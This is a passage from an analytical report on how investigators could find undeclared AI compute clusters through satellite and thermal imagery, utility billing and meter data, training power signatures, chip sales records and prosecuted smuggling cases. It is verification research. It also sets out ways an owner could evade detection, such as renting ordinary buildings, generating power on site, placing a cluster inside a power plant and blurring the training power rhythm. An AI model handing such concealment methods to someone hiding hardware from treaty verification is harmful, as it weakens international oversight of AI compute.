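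Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay in a narrow temperature range all day, because the chips and their cooling run constantly. This requires images of the same place at several different hours. Thermal images at this resolution have been scarce. SatVu probably took the Rockdale picture in 2023, before its first satellite failed that December, and Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* notes that the company had no satellite in orbit when it released the image. HotSat-2 launched on March 30, 2026. Imaging a site up to 20 times a day would require a larger group of satellites, which is still only planned. A steady temperature would still be a weak sign by itself, since cold stores and hospitals also run around the clock.

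Clouds block thermal cameras as well as ordinary ones. In a persistently cloudy region, an analyst may wait weeks for a usable image. That delay matters little for tracking construction but a lot for comparing thermal images taken at noon and midnight. Radar satellites can take images through cloud, but they record shape and texture instead of heat. The Federation of American Scientists lists both thermal and radar imaging of data centers as subjects for future research.

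### Searching without a tip

All the sites described so far were known to somebody before the analyst looked. Without that help, finding even very large data centers may not be feasible, according to the Federation of American Scientists study, because the buildings can be too generic. The study describes automated detection as mostly conceptual.

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, had already tried automated detection on a small scale. In 2025 he published *Data Center Classifier*, a program that judges whether a satellite image shows a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the two smallest was a university cluster. They rely on this result to conclude that satellites reliably find clusters of about 10,000 H100e.

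They do not say how many sites above 10 MW the sample contained, and the strength of the result depends on that number. A program that finds every one of a handful of sites may still miss a sizable fraction of sites outside the sample. The table gives the highest miss rate compatible with a perfect score at the usual 95% confidence level.

| Sites tested, all found | True miss rate could be as high as |
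|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |

The failures below 10 MW are just as inconclusive. The program missed all four sites of that size, but a program that caught half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in 16. The largest of the four had 3.2 MW, so the sample contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, and the program could start to fail anywhere in that range. That is about 1,600 to 5,000 H100s, allowing for cooling and other overheads.

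Koopmanschap and Barten also don't report how many ordinary buildings the program wrongly flagged, which matters as much for a real search. A program that called every building a data center would also find all the sites above 10 MW. Clymer's program did reject some buildings, since it missed four data centers, but a searcher would need to know how many hospitals and factories it wrongly flagged.

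*Infra-Bench CLS* (2026), a newer and larger test, measures how well AI models pretrained on images, mostly satellite data, can sort infrastructure into classes, including data centers. The F1 score combines the share of data centers a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. With the full training data, the seven pretrained models scored between 0.33 and 0.51 on data centers, against 0.29 for a baseline that uses random features. A model that found half the data centers and was wrong in half its alarms would score 0.5. The test adds only a simple classifier on top of each pretrained model, so a program trained specifically to find data centers should do better. But data centers are much rarer in a real landscape than in a set of labeled examples, so false alarms would make up a larger share of all alarms.

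Cost is a smaller obstacle, at least for a government. The Federation of American Scientists gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, depending on the area, resolution and provider. One pass over 100,000 km² of towns and industrial land would cost $1.5 million at the low end and tens of millions at the high end. Most research groups couldn't afford that, but an intelligence agency could pay for it every year, and agencies also have their own satellites.

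### Why a chiller on a roof means little

Clusters of 10 MW and 1 MW differ in how their cooling compares with that of ordinary buildings. A common rule of thumb is that a commercial building needs about 100 watts of cooling per square meter of floor. At that rate, the 9 to 15 MW of heat from 10,000 H100e would need the cooling plant of a building with 90,000 to 150,000 m² of floor, the size of a very large shopping mall. The cluster needs only about 2,000 m². An analyst who sees that much cooling equipment beside such a small building has good reason to look further.

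A cluster of 1,000 H100e produces about a tenth of the heat, so its cooling plant would suit an ordinary building of 9,000 to 15,000 m². Such buildings are common. The US government's 2018 survey of commercial buildings, from which Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures, counted about 5.9 million, of which 3%, or about 180,000, had central chillers. These buildings held 19% of the total floor space, so their average size was about 10,000 m². A cluster of 1,000 H100e therefore needs about as much cooling as the average American building with central chillers.

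The mismatch between cooling and floor space would still reveal the cluster if it stood alone in a 200 m² shed with two chillers outside, but not if it occupied one corner of a mid-sized office building or a former supermarket warehouse. A smaller cluster would be just as hard to spot in a small office, because at 100 H100e the outdoor equipment is the ordinary packaged air conditioning that serves 58% of US commercial floor space.

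Sharper images don't distinguish a cluster's cooling equipment from that of other buildings. Drones and aircraft can photograph a site from the side and resolve details of a few centimeters, which would let an analyst identify a chiller's model and look up its capacity, but hospitals and hotels use the same models. Drones and aircraft also need access to the airspace, which a government hiding a cluster can refuse.

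Baker and colleagues expect images to be most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. This is workable for a cluster of 10,000 H100e, because few small buildings have cooling plants that large, and many of those that do are data centers whose owners are easy to identify. For a cluster of 1,000 H100e, inspectors in the United States would start with about 180,000 buildings that have chillers, and an image would give them little reason to visit one before another.

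## Finding a cluster through its electricity use

A cluster of 1,000 H100e may look like a hotel from above, but the company that supplies its electricity has its address and measures its use. Utility records cover every customer on the grid and can show steady use through the night, which an overhead photograph can't. The records help only if a searcher can get them and few ordinary customers in the area use electricity in the same way.

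### What a utility can see at each size

A customer who wants a lot of power has to request a connection, and the utility's engineers check whether the local lines can carry the load. The utility may also have to install a transformer, which lowers the grid's voltage to the level that buildings use. Once the site is running, its meter gives the utility a monthly total for the bill. Smart meters also record use in short intervals, so the utility can see whether demand falls at night.

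The monthly figures below assume full power around the clock. Data centers average 60–80% of their capacity, so real bills would be lower.

| Size (H100e) | Facility power | Electricity per month | Supply the site would usually need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14 kW | 10,000 kWh | The existing supply of a shop or workshop |
| 100 | 130–200 kW | 95,000–150,000 kWh | Often the existing supply of a supermarket or small factory |
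| 1,000 | 1.3–2 MW | 0.95–1.5 million kWh | Its own transformer, unless the building already has a large one |
| 10,000 | 13–20 MW | 9.5–15 million kWh | Dedicated lines from a substation, after an engineering study |
| 100,000 | 130–200 MW | 95–150 million kWh | Its own substation on the high-voltage network |

An owner can avoid a connection request by taking over a building that already has a large enough power supply. If a closed paper mill still had its connection, the utility would notice only that a large customer had returned. Many connection requests are also for projects that may never be built. EUCI's *Facing a growing crypto-mining sector, the U.S. to require reports* puts requests from cryptocurrency miners in Texas at 41 gigawatts, of which only 9 had approved planning studies.

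The steadiness of the load is a better clue than its size. Engineers measure steadiness with the load factor, which is average power divided by peak power. An office that peaks at 200 kW and averages 80 kW has a load factor of 0.4. A training cluster with the same peak might average 150 kW, for a load factor of 0.75. A cluster that answers users' requests may have a lower load factor because users send fewer requests at night.

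A cluster's electricity use is harder to notice when it shares a meter with a larger customer. In a hospital that already draws 2 MW, a cluster of 100 H100e would add 6–10%, and a new wing could add as much. The utility's best chance of finding a cluster might be to compare a customer's electricity use with its past use, since a cluster appears as a sudden, permanent increase. But a new tenant or cold room can cause a similar increase.

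### Who holds the records

The local utility has the bills and meter readings, and the grid operator sees the flow through substations. Outsiders see very little of this data. *We Can't Manage What We Can't Measure*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticizes the lack of standard public reporting on data centers' electricity use in the United States. Grid operators worry about the largest sites. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability, issued an alert at its highest level about data center loads, according to the same group's *Information is Power* (2026). A 2 MW customer is too small to cause that kind of concern.

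Even a government can have trouble assembling the records of its own utilities. When the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics office, tried to estimate how much electricity cryptocurrency miners were using, it could only narrow the answer to between 0.6% and 2.3% of national consumption (*Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations*, 2024). EIA identified 137 mines but had locations for just 52, according to EUCI. The 137 mines had a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW, or 75 MW each on average, which is far larger than a cluster of 10,000 H100e.

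These mines were mostly ordinary businesses, and their utilities knew where they were. But Truthout's *Crypto Mining May Use More Electricity Than the Entire State of Washington* explains that the data on large mines are often in private contracts with utilities, while small mines are often exempt from local permits and move in search of cheaper power. EIA began an emergency survey of the miners and then discontinued it. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* still listed better tracking of the mines' size as something Congress could consider.

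A foreign investigator has no right to see any of these records and would usually need the other country's government to request them. That may work in a country that wants to stop smuggling, but is unlikely to work in China, where state-owned companies run the grid and buying smuggled chips is not illegal. If a government refuses, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest stealing the grid data or placing devices that measure the grid's activity. Both are intelligence operations, and are easier to aim at a site already under suspicion.

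Wasil and colleagues cite a precedent for using energy data to check a government's claims. Economists have compared China's electricity consumption with its reported economic growth and concluded that the growth figures may be too high. But national totals are too coarse for finding a cluster. China uses roughly 10 trillion kWh a year, and a 200 MW site running constantly would use less than 0.02% of that.

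### How many customers look the same

Even with electricity records, an investigator would have many data centers to check. Pilz and Heim's 2023 survey estimated that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide drew more than 10 MW, with 70% confidence, and that 10,000 to 30,000 drew more than 0.1 MW. They thought their estimate for those above 10 MW was probably too low, because their data missed many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves. Scher and Thiergart put the number above 10 MW at about 500.

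Newer counts are higher but aren't broken down by power. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, counted 1,136 large data centers belonging to the biggest cloud companies at the end of 2024, twice as many as five years earlier, according to Digitalisation World's *Hyperscale data centre count hits 1,136*. The online directory Cloudscene listed more than 11,700 data centers of all sizes in May 2026, according to Fleck's *Which Countries Have The Most Data Centers* (2026). It listed 5,427 in the United States but only 449 in China, fewer than in Germany, so it probably misses many Chinese sites. ABI Research's *Data Centers by Region, Size, Company* forecasts a little over 10,000 worldwide by 2030, fewer than Cloudscene already lists, so the two evidently define a data center differently.

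At 10 MW and above, the facilities whose electricity use could be mistaken for a diverted cluster's include perhaps one or two thousand data centers, large cryptocurrency mines, and factories that run continuously, such as smelters, chip plants and paper mills. An analyst with complete records could rule out most of them without a site visit, for example by checking a smelter's metal sales or finding a cloud company's name on a contract.

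Identifying a cluster through desk research gets much harder at 1 to 2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten can only narrow the number of data centers of 1 MW or more to between about 1,325 and 30,000. They also list large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores and telephone exchanges as customers with steady demand, but don't estimate how many there are. At 100 kW, a cluster must be distinguished from mid-size businesses with refrigeration or round-the-clock operations, and the United States has millions of those. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a 100 H100e cluster has no distinctive power signature.

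### The rhythm of training

A steady load of 1 MW could belong to a cold store or a cluster, but a meter that takes readings much more often might distinguish them. When a large group of chips trains a model, they all calculate for a fraction of a second, then use less power while they exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated the power use of a data center and wrote a program to look for the cycle. In real training the length of the cycle varies, because one overheated chip can hold up all the others, so the program tracks these changes.

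The program detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate, provided the meter took at least two readings a second. An owner can blur the rhythm by varying the amount of work in each cycle. The most extreme version of this trick hid training in up to 73% of five-minute samples, but over a whole day the program still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, the trick required 93–267% more compute to train an equally good model.

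A smart meter that takes a reading every 15 minutes averages about 900 of these cycles, so the rhythm disappears from billing data. Recording it clearly would take a special meter on the site's supply, which requires already knowing about the site. A substation meter would pick up the rhythm mixed with the electricity use of a whole district, whereas in the simulation the main job accounted for 90% of the computers' peak power. Kimpson and colleagues also warn that other machines with a similar cycle would trigger the program, and they have not yet tried it on a real data center. The method looks most promising for checking what a declared site is doing.

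### What gave away Malaysia's illegal miners

Thousands of small cryptocurrency mining sites have already tried to hide their steady electricity use from a utility. Mining machines, like AI servers, run day and night and turn their electricity into heat. Illegal miners in Malaysia put them in rented shops, warehouses and quiet houses, and install heavy ventilation and soundproofing, according to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site.

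Malaysian authorities seized 75,578 mining machines in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026, or about 25 per raid, according to ChinaTechNews' *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). A mining machine typically draws around 3 kW, so the average raided site used about 75 kW, as much as five H100 servers with their cooling. Many of the sites therefore used less power than a 100 H100e cluster would, which seems to contradict the idea that such loads leave no trace.

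The miners stole electricity by bypassing meters and tapping power lines, and the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, searched for the losses. *RM4.57 bil in power stolen for crypto mining since 2020, Parliament told* (Eng, 2025) reports that the utility identified 13,827 premises between 2020 and August 2025. The utility keeps a database of suspected premises and their tenants, has installed smart meters that detect tampering, and is testing meters on local transformers. A transformer meter measures all the electricity that flows to a group of customers. If 300 kW goes out and the customers' own meters account for only 225 kW, someone is taking the other 75 kW. This method would not detect a customer who paid for those 75 kW.

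Cryptocurrency miners have a strong reason to steal electricity. In July 2026, police in the Malaysian state of Johor seized 71 machines that had been running for about a month in four rented premises, according to Malaysiakini's *How crypto miners are stealing power in Southeast Asia* (2026). The operation had a manager and two technicians, and reportedly mined coins worth S$25,200 to S$31,500, according to The Straits Times' *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (2026). At 3 kW each, the machines would have used about 150,000 kWh. At RM0.50 per kWh, that would have cost about S$24,000, most of the coins' reported value.

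The owner of AI chips has much less reason to steal electricity. An H100 server and its cooling use at most about 120,000 kWh a year, which costs $12,000 at 10 cents per kWh, while the server costs around $300,000. Stealing the electricity would save about 4% of the server's price each year and add a risk of exposure that the owner doesn't otherwise face.

Even miners who stole electricity could often operate for a long time. Tenaga's reported losses of RM4.57 billion come to about RM330,000 per site, enough at the same assumed price to run an average site of 75 kW for about a year. Raids also don't keep miners away for long. The Star's *Perak Tengah cops seize 62 crypto mining rigs over RM60,000 electricity theft* (2026) reports that police seized 62 machines at two operations in the town of Seri Iskandar in July 2026, and *48 mesin bitcoin dirampas di Seri Iskandar* (Astro Awani) reports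 that they seized another 48 there in November. Nobody knows how many sites the utility has missed, and its count of thefts would not include miners who paid their bills.

### Sacramento's search through household bills

A search for indoor cannabis in California is a closer parallel, because it looked for high consumption on customers' own meters. Growers need strong lamps and air conditioning, which raise their electricity use. For a decade, Sacramento's public utility searched its customers' records and gave police more than 33,000 tips about homes with high use, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that took the utility to court. The threshold for suspicion fell from 7,000 kWh a month in 2014 to 2,800 kWh in 2023, or from a continuous draw of about 9.6 kW to 3.8 kW.

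An H100 server in a house would easily have exceeded the lower threshold. With its cooling, it uses about 10,000 kWh a month at full power and at least 6,000 kWh at the average load of a typical data center. Police sometimes asked for even simpler searches. EFF's *Stipulation re voluminous evidence* (2025), a court document, lists a 2015 request for any use "over 5,000 watts" in a single zip code, and the server draws twice that even without cooling.

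A search of billing records can pick out a single AI server if it is in a home. The same server in the back of a restaurant would add a fairly ordinary amount to a commercial bill, so an owner who knows about the search could avoid detection by renting a shop.

The search could also mistake ordinary homes for cannabis grows. The utility's own analysts admitted that a high reading could come from air conditioning, a heat pump or a large house. Police clearly found some growers, since the city imposed at least $100 million in fines over two years on owners of properties where cannabis turned up, according to EFF. The fines don't show what share of the tips were right. A court has since ruled that the utility can't give police customers' data without evidence to support a suspicion of a particular crime, and EFF argues that this binds public utilities throughout California. The data keep getting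 more detailed, and nearly all of the utility's customers now have meters that record their use every 15 minutes, according to the American magazine Reason. A state looking for undeclared AI chips could pass a law to allow such a search, but the records would cover only its own territory.

### Power without the grid

An owner can avoid the utility by generating electricity on site, but the fuel deliveries can then attract attention. A diesel generator produces a little under 4 kWh per liter. A cluster of 100 H100s would need about 1,300 liters a day, or one 30,000-liter tanker every three to four weeks, which is easy to explain at a farm or a construction yard. A thousand H100s would need a tanker every two or three days, and 10,000 would need about four every day.

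Gas is more practical for large sites. A turbine that turns 35% of its fuel's energy into electricity would burn about 130,000 cubic meters of gas a day to supply 20 MW. In practice that requires a pipeline, so a gas company would have records much like the ones the owner was trying to avoid.

Generating power on site almost triples the heat the site gives off compared with grid power. The 20 MW that reaches the cluster ends up as heat either way, and the turbines release another 37 MW, mostly as exhaust at around 500°C. Part of this heat leaves through a few hot stacks, which a thermal satellite could detect more easily than a bank of chillers. The turbines also usually need an air-quality permit, and they stand outdoors, where aerial photographs can show them, as happened at xAI's site in Memphis. Solar panels avoid the fuel and the exhaust, but supplying 20 MW around the clock would take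 at least a square kilometer of them and many batteries.

However, turbines beside a data center are becoming less suspicious. Long waits for grid connections are pushing some data center owners to pay for their own generation, and places such as Ireland and Texas have "bring your own power" rules, according to JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Market Outlook*. Koopmanschap and Barten worry that such policies could make off-grid sites look normal.

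A government could also put the cluster inside a power station, as Wasil and colleagues mention. Coal plants commonly use 5% or more of their output to run their own pumps and fans. In a 1,000 MW plant, a 20 MW cluster would raise that share by only two percentage points, and a turbine hall or large cooling system would not look out of place. Someone comparing the plant's fuel with the electricity it sold might notice the difference, but could attribute it to poor maintenance. EUCI reports that EIA tracked generation at five small American power plants where cryptocurrency miners had set up, but EIA already knew the miners were there.

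A naval reactor would also remove the need for fuel deliveries, since it could run for years without refueling, and it could release its waste heat into the sea. Scher and Thiergart note that naval reactors reach the low hundreds of megawatts, in the range that 100,000 H100s need. This probably overstates what one reactor could run, because naval reactors are often rated by the heat they produce, and at best about a third of that becomes electricity. A reactor producing 200 MW of heat would supply about 65 MW of electricity, enough for about 33,000 H100s. Only six countries operate nuclear-powered submarines, so this option is available to a few governments but not to smugglers.

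## Following chips and other purchases

An owner who hides a cluster inside a coal plant can keep it out of the utility's records, but still has to buy the chips. Very few companies can make them, so nearly every diverted AI chip started out as an ordinary product with a manufacturer, a serial number and a first buyer. Even if the building looks ordinary, investigators can use records of these details to look for missing chips, by comparing the chips that left the factory with those that have turned up where they should be.

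### What a buyer cannot avoid

Koopmanschap and Barten list the tightest bottlenecks in making AI chips, the steps that very few companies can carry out. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step, which joins each processor to its memory. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few sites could in principle count every advanced chip these companies produce, and in the worst case a government could halt production there.

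China has a partly separate supply chain. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes some of Huawei's Ascend chips, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. Counting those chips would require Beijing's cooperation. A government could also try to build a chip factory in secret, but Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory that can make frontier chips is still too large and complex to hide. They expect hiding a factory to get easier if an agreement ever has to cover much smaller amounts of compute. Even then, they argue, the factory would be easier to find than the clusters it supplied.

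A large cluster needs other equipment besides chips. The table below gives estimates for H100 clusters, assuming 64-port switches, like Nvidia's QM9700, and a network in which every chip has its own fast connection and can reach any other chip at full speed, which is the usual aim for training.

| Purchase | 8 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | Who else buys it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-chip servers | 1 | 125 | 1,250 | Cloud companies, research institutes |
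| Fast 64-port switches | None | About 50 | About 800 | Cloud companies, supercomputing centers |
| Fast links between machines | None | About 2,000 | About 30,000 | The same |
| Transformers of 2.5 MW | None | 1 | 8 | Factories, hospitals, shopping malls |
| Cooling | One air conditioner | One or two chillers and a spare | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Hospitals, hotels, large offices |

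The manufacturer wires a server's eight chips together inside the case, so someone who buys one server needs no network switch. In a cluster of 10,000 chips, most of the 30,000 links would have to be optical, because copper cables only work over a few meters at the required speeds. The buyer of such a cluster would place some of the larger networking orders in the country.

An owner can shorten the list of equipment to buy a little. A cluster that only answers users' requests needs much less networking, since one server can hold a fairly large model. A training cluster can also use fewer switches if the owner accepts slower training. Cooling distribution units, which pump coolant through liquid-cooled racks, are optional because Nvidia's eight-chip H100 and B300 servers can be air-cooled, although its 72-chip racks need the units. But nobody can run 10,000 chips without several transformers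 and a large cooling plant.

Transformers and chillers are poor evidence because so many ordinary customers buy them. Fast switches have fewer other buyers and can be a clue to a cluster's size. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, by C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, describes a contract that Peking University's Health Science Centre awarded for a hospital's AI platform. The order included a QM9700 switch, which is under US export controls. One of these switches can connect the 64 chips in eight servers, and a buyer with a single server would have no use for it. The contract suggests that the buyer had several fast servers or planned to get them, although the AI servers it listed were Huawei's.

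### How far the sales records reach

Epoch AI publishes the most detailed public estimate of who owns the world's AI chips. According to that estimate, as cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips (78%) can be traced to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI assigns 1.12 million to China as a whole, and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

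They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, but the limit is very loose. The computers in a cluster of a million H100s would draw about 1,450 MW, more than those at the largest known AI site in the world and too much to hide. A searcher would start to learn something new from chip totals only if the unexplained remainder fell below about 10,000 chips, the cluster size at which detection by satellite starts to become unreliable.

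At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI's latest ownership data. These companies have little reason to smuggle chips, so an investigator looking for diverted compute can mostly concentrate on the other 29%. That is still about 6 million H100e, spread over many owners.

"Traced" also overstates what the data show, because nobody has followed individual chips from the factory to these buyers. Epoch AI (2026) estimates their purchases, starting from Nvidia's disclosure that its four or five biggest customers account for about half of its data center revenue. It divides that half among the large cloud companies using analysts' estimates, then adjusts the result slightly based on the companies' capital spending.

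This is a sensible way to estimate who has the most chips, but it can't show that a particular batch is missing. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips smuggled to China through 2025 make up about 3% of the world's AI compute. An error of a few percentage points in the biggest customers' share would be enough to hide all the smuggled chips.

Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't reveal where they are or who is using them. A cloud company may have chips in dozens of countries, and its purchase records may not show which chips went where. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier AI developers don't own the chips they train on, and in September 2026 Epoch AI launched separate estimates of the compute that five leading developers use. Chips can therefore be diverted without changing owner or location, for example when a cloud company rents them to a customer it isn't allowed to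 serve.

A company may import far more chips than can be found at its sites. The Singapore company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from its founding in 2023 to November 2025, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI cites. When Nvidia cataloged the company's hardware across its sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. An ownership table would have credited Megaspeed with all 136,000, including the roughly 50,000 that Nvidia did not find.

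Chips can be absent for innocent reasons, such as waiting in a warehouse until a building is finished, and under Epoch AI's model it is possible that none of the 50,000 were diverted. In November 2026 the US government added Megaspeed to a trade blacklist, citing a significant risk that it was involved in diverting chips, according to Raw Story's *Nvidia's most powerful banned chips turn up at Chinese site* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

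Counting chips on site is a powerful check, but a single count may not be enough. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 chips for a Chinese appliance company, which was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia. Epoch AI still lists those chips as allegedly diverted, so the inspection apparently didn't stop the sale. Requiring inspections for large orders also gives smugglers a reason to place several smaller orders instead.

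### How diverted chips have come to light

The known cases give some idea of which evidence works at which size. The table lists them roughly by number of chips.

| Case | Chips | What exposed them | Where they were |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Telecom's network | 32 | Monitoring data open to the internet | Unknown |
| Chinese universities and institutes | 56 | Procurement contracts | Presumably with the buyers |
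| Shanghai data center | A 72-chip rack and a second server | Loan filings | A known building |
| Shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia | 50 shipments, perhaps 350 chips | Trade data | Hong Kong and mainland China |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400, plus 50 that agents stopped | Prosecution | China |
| Hao Global, Texas | 1,776 | Prosecution | China |
| DeepSeek | No official count | An unnamed US official, then the models themselves | Inner Mongolia, according to the official |
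| Earthmade Computer, California | $300 million of servers, perhaps 8,000 chips | Prosecution | China |
| Supermicro employees | About 80,000 | Prosecution | At least half in China, prosecutors believe |

The two figures marked "perhaps" are rough conversions from dollar values, assuming $300,000 per eight-chip server. As reported, none of these cases began with an electricity bill or a picture of a building. Five of them involve fewer than 1,000 chips, and both methods work poorly at that size.

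#### Prosecutions

*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that US prosecutors have charged eleven people since November 2025 in four cases involving about $974 million of chips and servers. The alleged schemes are similar in that a front company buys the hardware, false paperwork hides the real customer, and the goods pass through another country, usually in Southeast Asia.

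Janford Realtor, a Tampa company with a real estate name, sent 400 older A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand and received $3.89 million in wire transfers. By Epoch AI's conversion, the shipment was equivalent to only 126 H100s, which would fit in a shipping container. Hao Global bought H100s and H200s from a supplier in North Carolina and shipped them abroad labeled as "adapter modules". The scheme involved $160 million of chips, and 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China, according to the plea deal. In the newest case, from October 2026, prosecutors accuse Earthmade Computer of sending servers from Los Angeles to China through Kuala Lumpur.

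The Supermicro case is much bigger than the others. Prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker of selling $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia that passed $510 million of them on to China in the spring of 2025. They also allege that the buyer could not store or use most of what it ordered. Anyone who compared the orders with the buyer's floor space and power supply could have noticed this. That check is much easier than finding a hidden cluster, because the seller knows the buyer's address and can ask to see the data center.

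A criminal case usually shows how the chips left the legal supply chain and how the money moved, but it tends to reveal much less about the building where the chips ended up, because the defendants were middlemen. It can also take a long time. Epoch AI notes a long gap between the Commerce Department's hold on Supermicro's shipments to the buyer and the public disclosure of the allegations. A cluster could have trained several models in the meantime.

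The agency that enforces the export rules is also small compared with the trade it polices. CNAS calculated in 2025 that smugglers had probably made $140 million in profit on three reported deals, while the agency's yearly budget for export enforcement was $55 million. CNAS recommended paying people who report violations, as the US securities regulator does. The regulator's program has paid more than $2.2 billion in rewards since 2011, which implies at least $7 billion in penalties. An insider can report a cluster of any size, but a smaller cluster needs fewer staff and so has fewer potential informants.

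#### Contracts and trade data

Some buyers have to publish their purchases. C4ADS searched Chinese government procurement documents from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $1.7 million. One contract supplied only four A100s to a state-owned communications institute, and Shanghai Maritime University issued a tender for two A800s and ten gaming cards. Sellers often bury the restricted chips in large orders that cover many products, so finding them requires reading the item lists.

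A search that can pick up a purchase of two chips is far more sensitive than a satellite, but it covers only buyers who publish their contracts. Epoch AI's median estimate is that about 280,000 chips were smuggled in 2025, or roughly 150,000 over a period as long as the one C4ADS searched. The 56 chips are about one in 2,700 of those 150,000. C4ADS is confident that its findings understate the true volume, partly because it counted only chips explicitly named in the documents.

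It also found, in trade data from Southeast Asia, 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 per shipment, which is close to the price of one eight-chip server. A search for Nvidia's product names would miss mislabeled shipments, such as those that CNAS says smugglers had relabeled as tea or toys.

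#### Loans against the hardware

The loan filing that revealed the rack in Shanghai gave the rack's serial number because a lender needs to know which machine it has a claim on. The borrower, Shanghai Shuoyao, describes its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation", and Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed sent the hardware.

A second company at the same site, Shanghai Kezhan, had listed a server with Blackwell chips in the paperwork for a 90 million yuan loan, The Business Times reports. The lender was a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency. Kezhan got the loan in late 2025 and Bloomberg published its findings in November 2026, so the evidence existed for about a year before it became public.

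These borrowers took less care than a smuggler would, but they had little reason to be careful, because having the chips isn't illegal in China. A 10,000-chip cluster costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so its owner is quite likely to need a loan, and the lender will want to know what the collateral is. The owner of a single server can pay for it outright. A government hiding a cluster from treaty inspectors can also pay from its own budget and keep the records secret.

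#### Machines that report on themselves

In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava reported finding 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips on the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company. The Information first reported the finding in *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network*. The chips are equivalent to about 73 H100e and would fill four servers, which would need less than 100 kW including cooling.

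Lava found the Nvidia B300 chips on China Telecom's network through an Nvidia program that collects readings such as a chip's temperature and workload for the people who maintain it. *Tiltott Nvidia chipeket találtak Kínában* (2026), on the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu, reports that anyone could read the data without a password. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that Lava could identify the chips but couldn't pinpoint their physical location. China Telecom also sells network connections and hosting to other companies, so an address on its network doesn't prove that it owns the machines.

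Cluster size barely affects internet scanning, which finds one unprotected server about as easily as a thousand and costs little even for the whole internet. But owners can defeat a scan by setting a password or keeping the machines off the public internet, so scanning mostly finds owners who aren't trying to hide. Searching for the data traffic a cluster exchanges with the outside world is a separate method that is harder to avoid.

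#### DeepSeek's chips

The source of the information is least clear in the case of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026) that the company had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, which were probably at its data center in Inner Mongolia. The official did not say how many chips there were and declined to say how the government knew. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips.

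If DeepSeek did try, it seems to have missed one. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reported evidence from the models that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies had published. Before training, a program fills a new model with random numbers. Their sequence depends on a starting value called a seed and on the layout of the chip that generates them, including its number of processor cores. Training changes the numbers but leaves traces of the originals.

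Will DePue, who wrote the report, recovered those traces and searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and layouts for one that reproduced them. In a search of that size, chance alone would be expected to produce a best match about 8 standard deviations from the average. For the six models that matched Blackwell chips, the strongest matches ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

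The result is strong public evidence that someone started these models on Blackwell chips, and reasonable but weaker evidence that the same chips did the training. It isn't evidence of smuggling, because the chips could have been outside China, where Chinese companies have been able to rent them legally. DePue says the findings don't establish where the chips were or whether anyone broke the export rules. The Reuters report gives a location, but no public evidence for it.

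The method also can't distinguish H100s and H200s from the H800, a version that Nvidia sold legally to China before the rules tightened in 2023. All three leave the same pattern, so a model trained on smuggled H100s would look like one trained on legal chips. The method also needs the model's internal numbers, so it doesn't work on models that their owners keep private.

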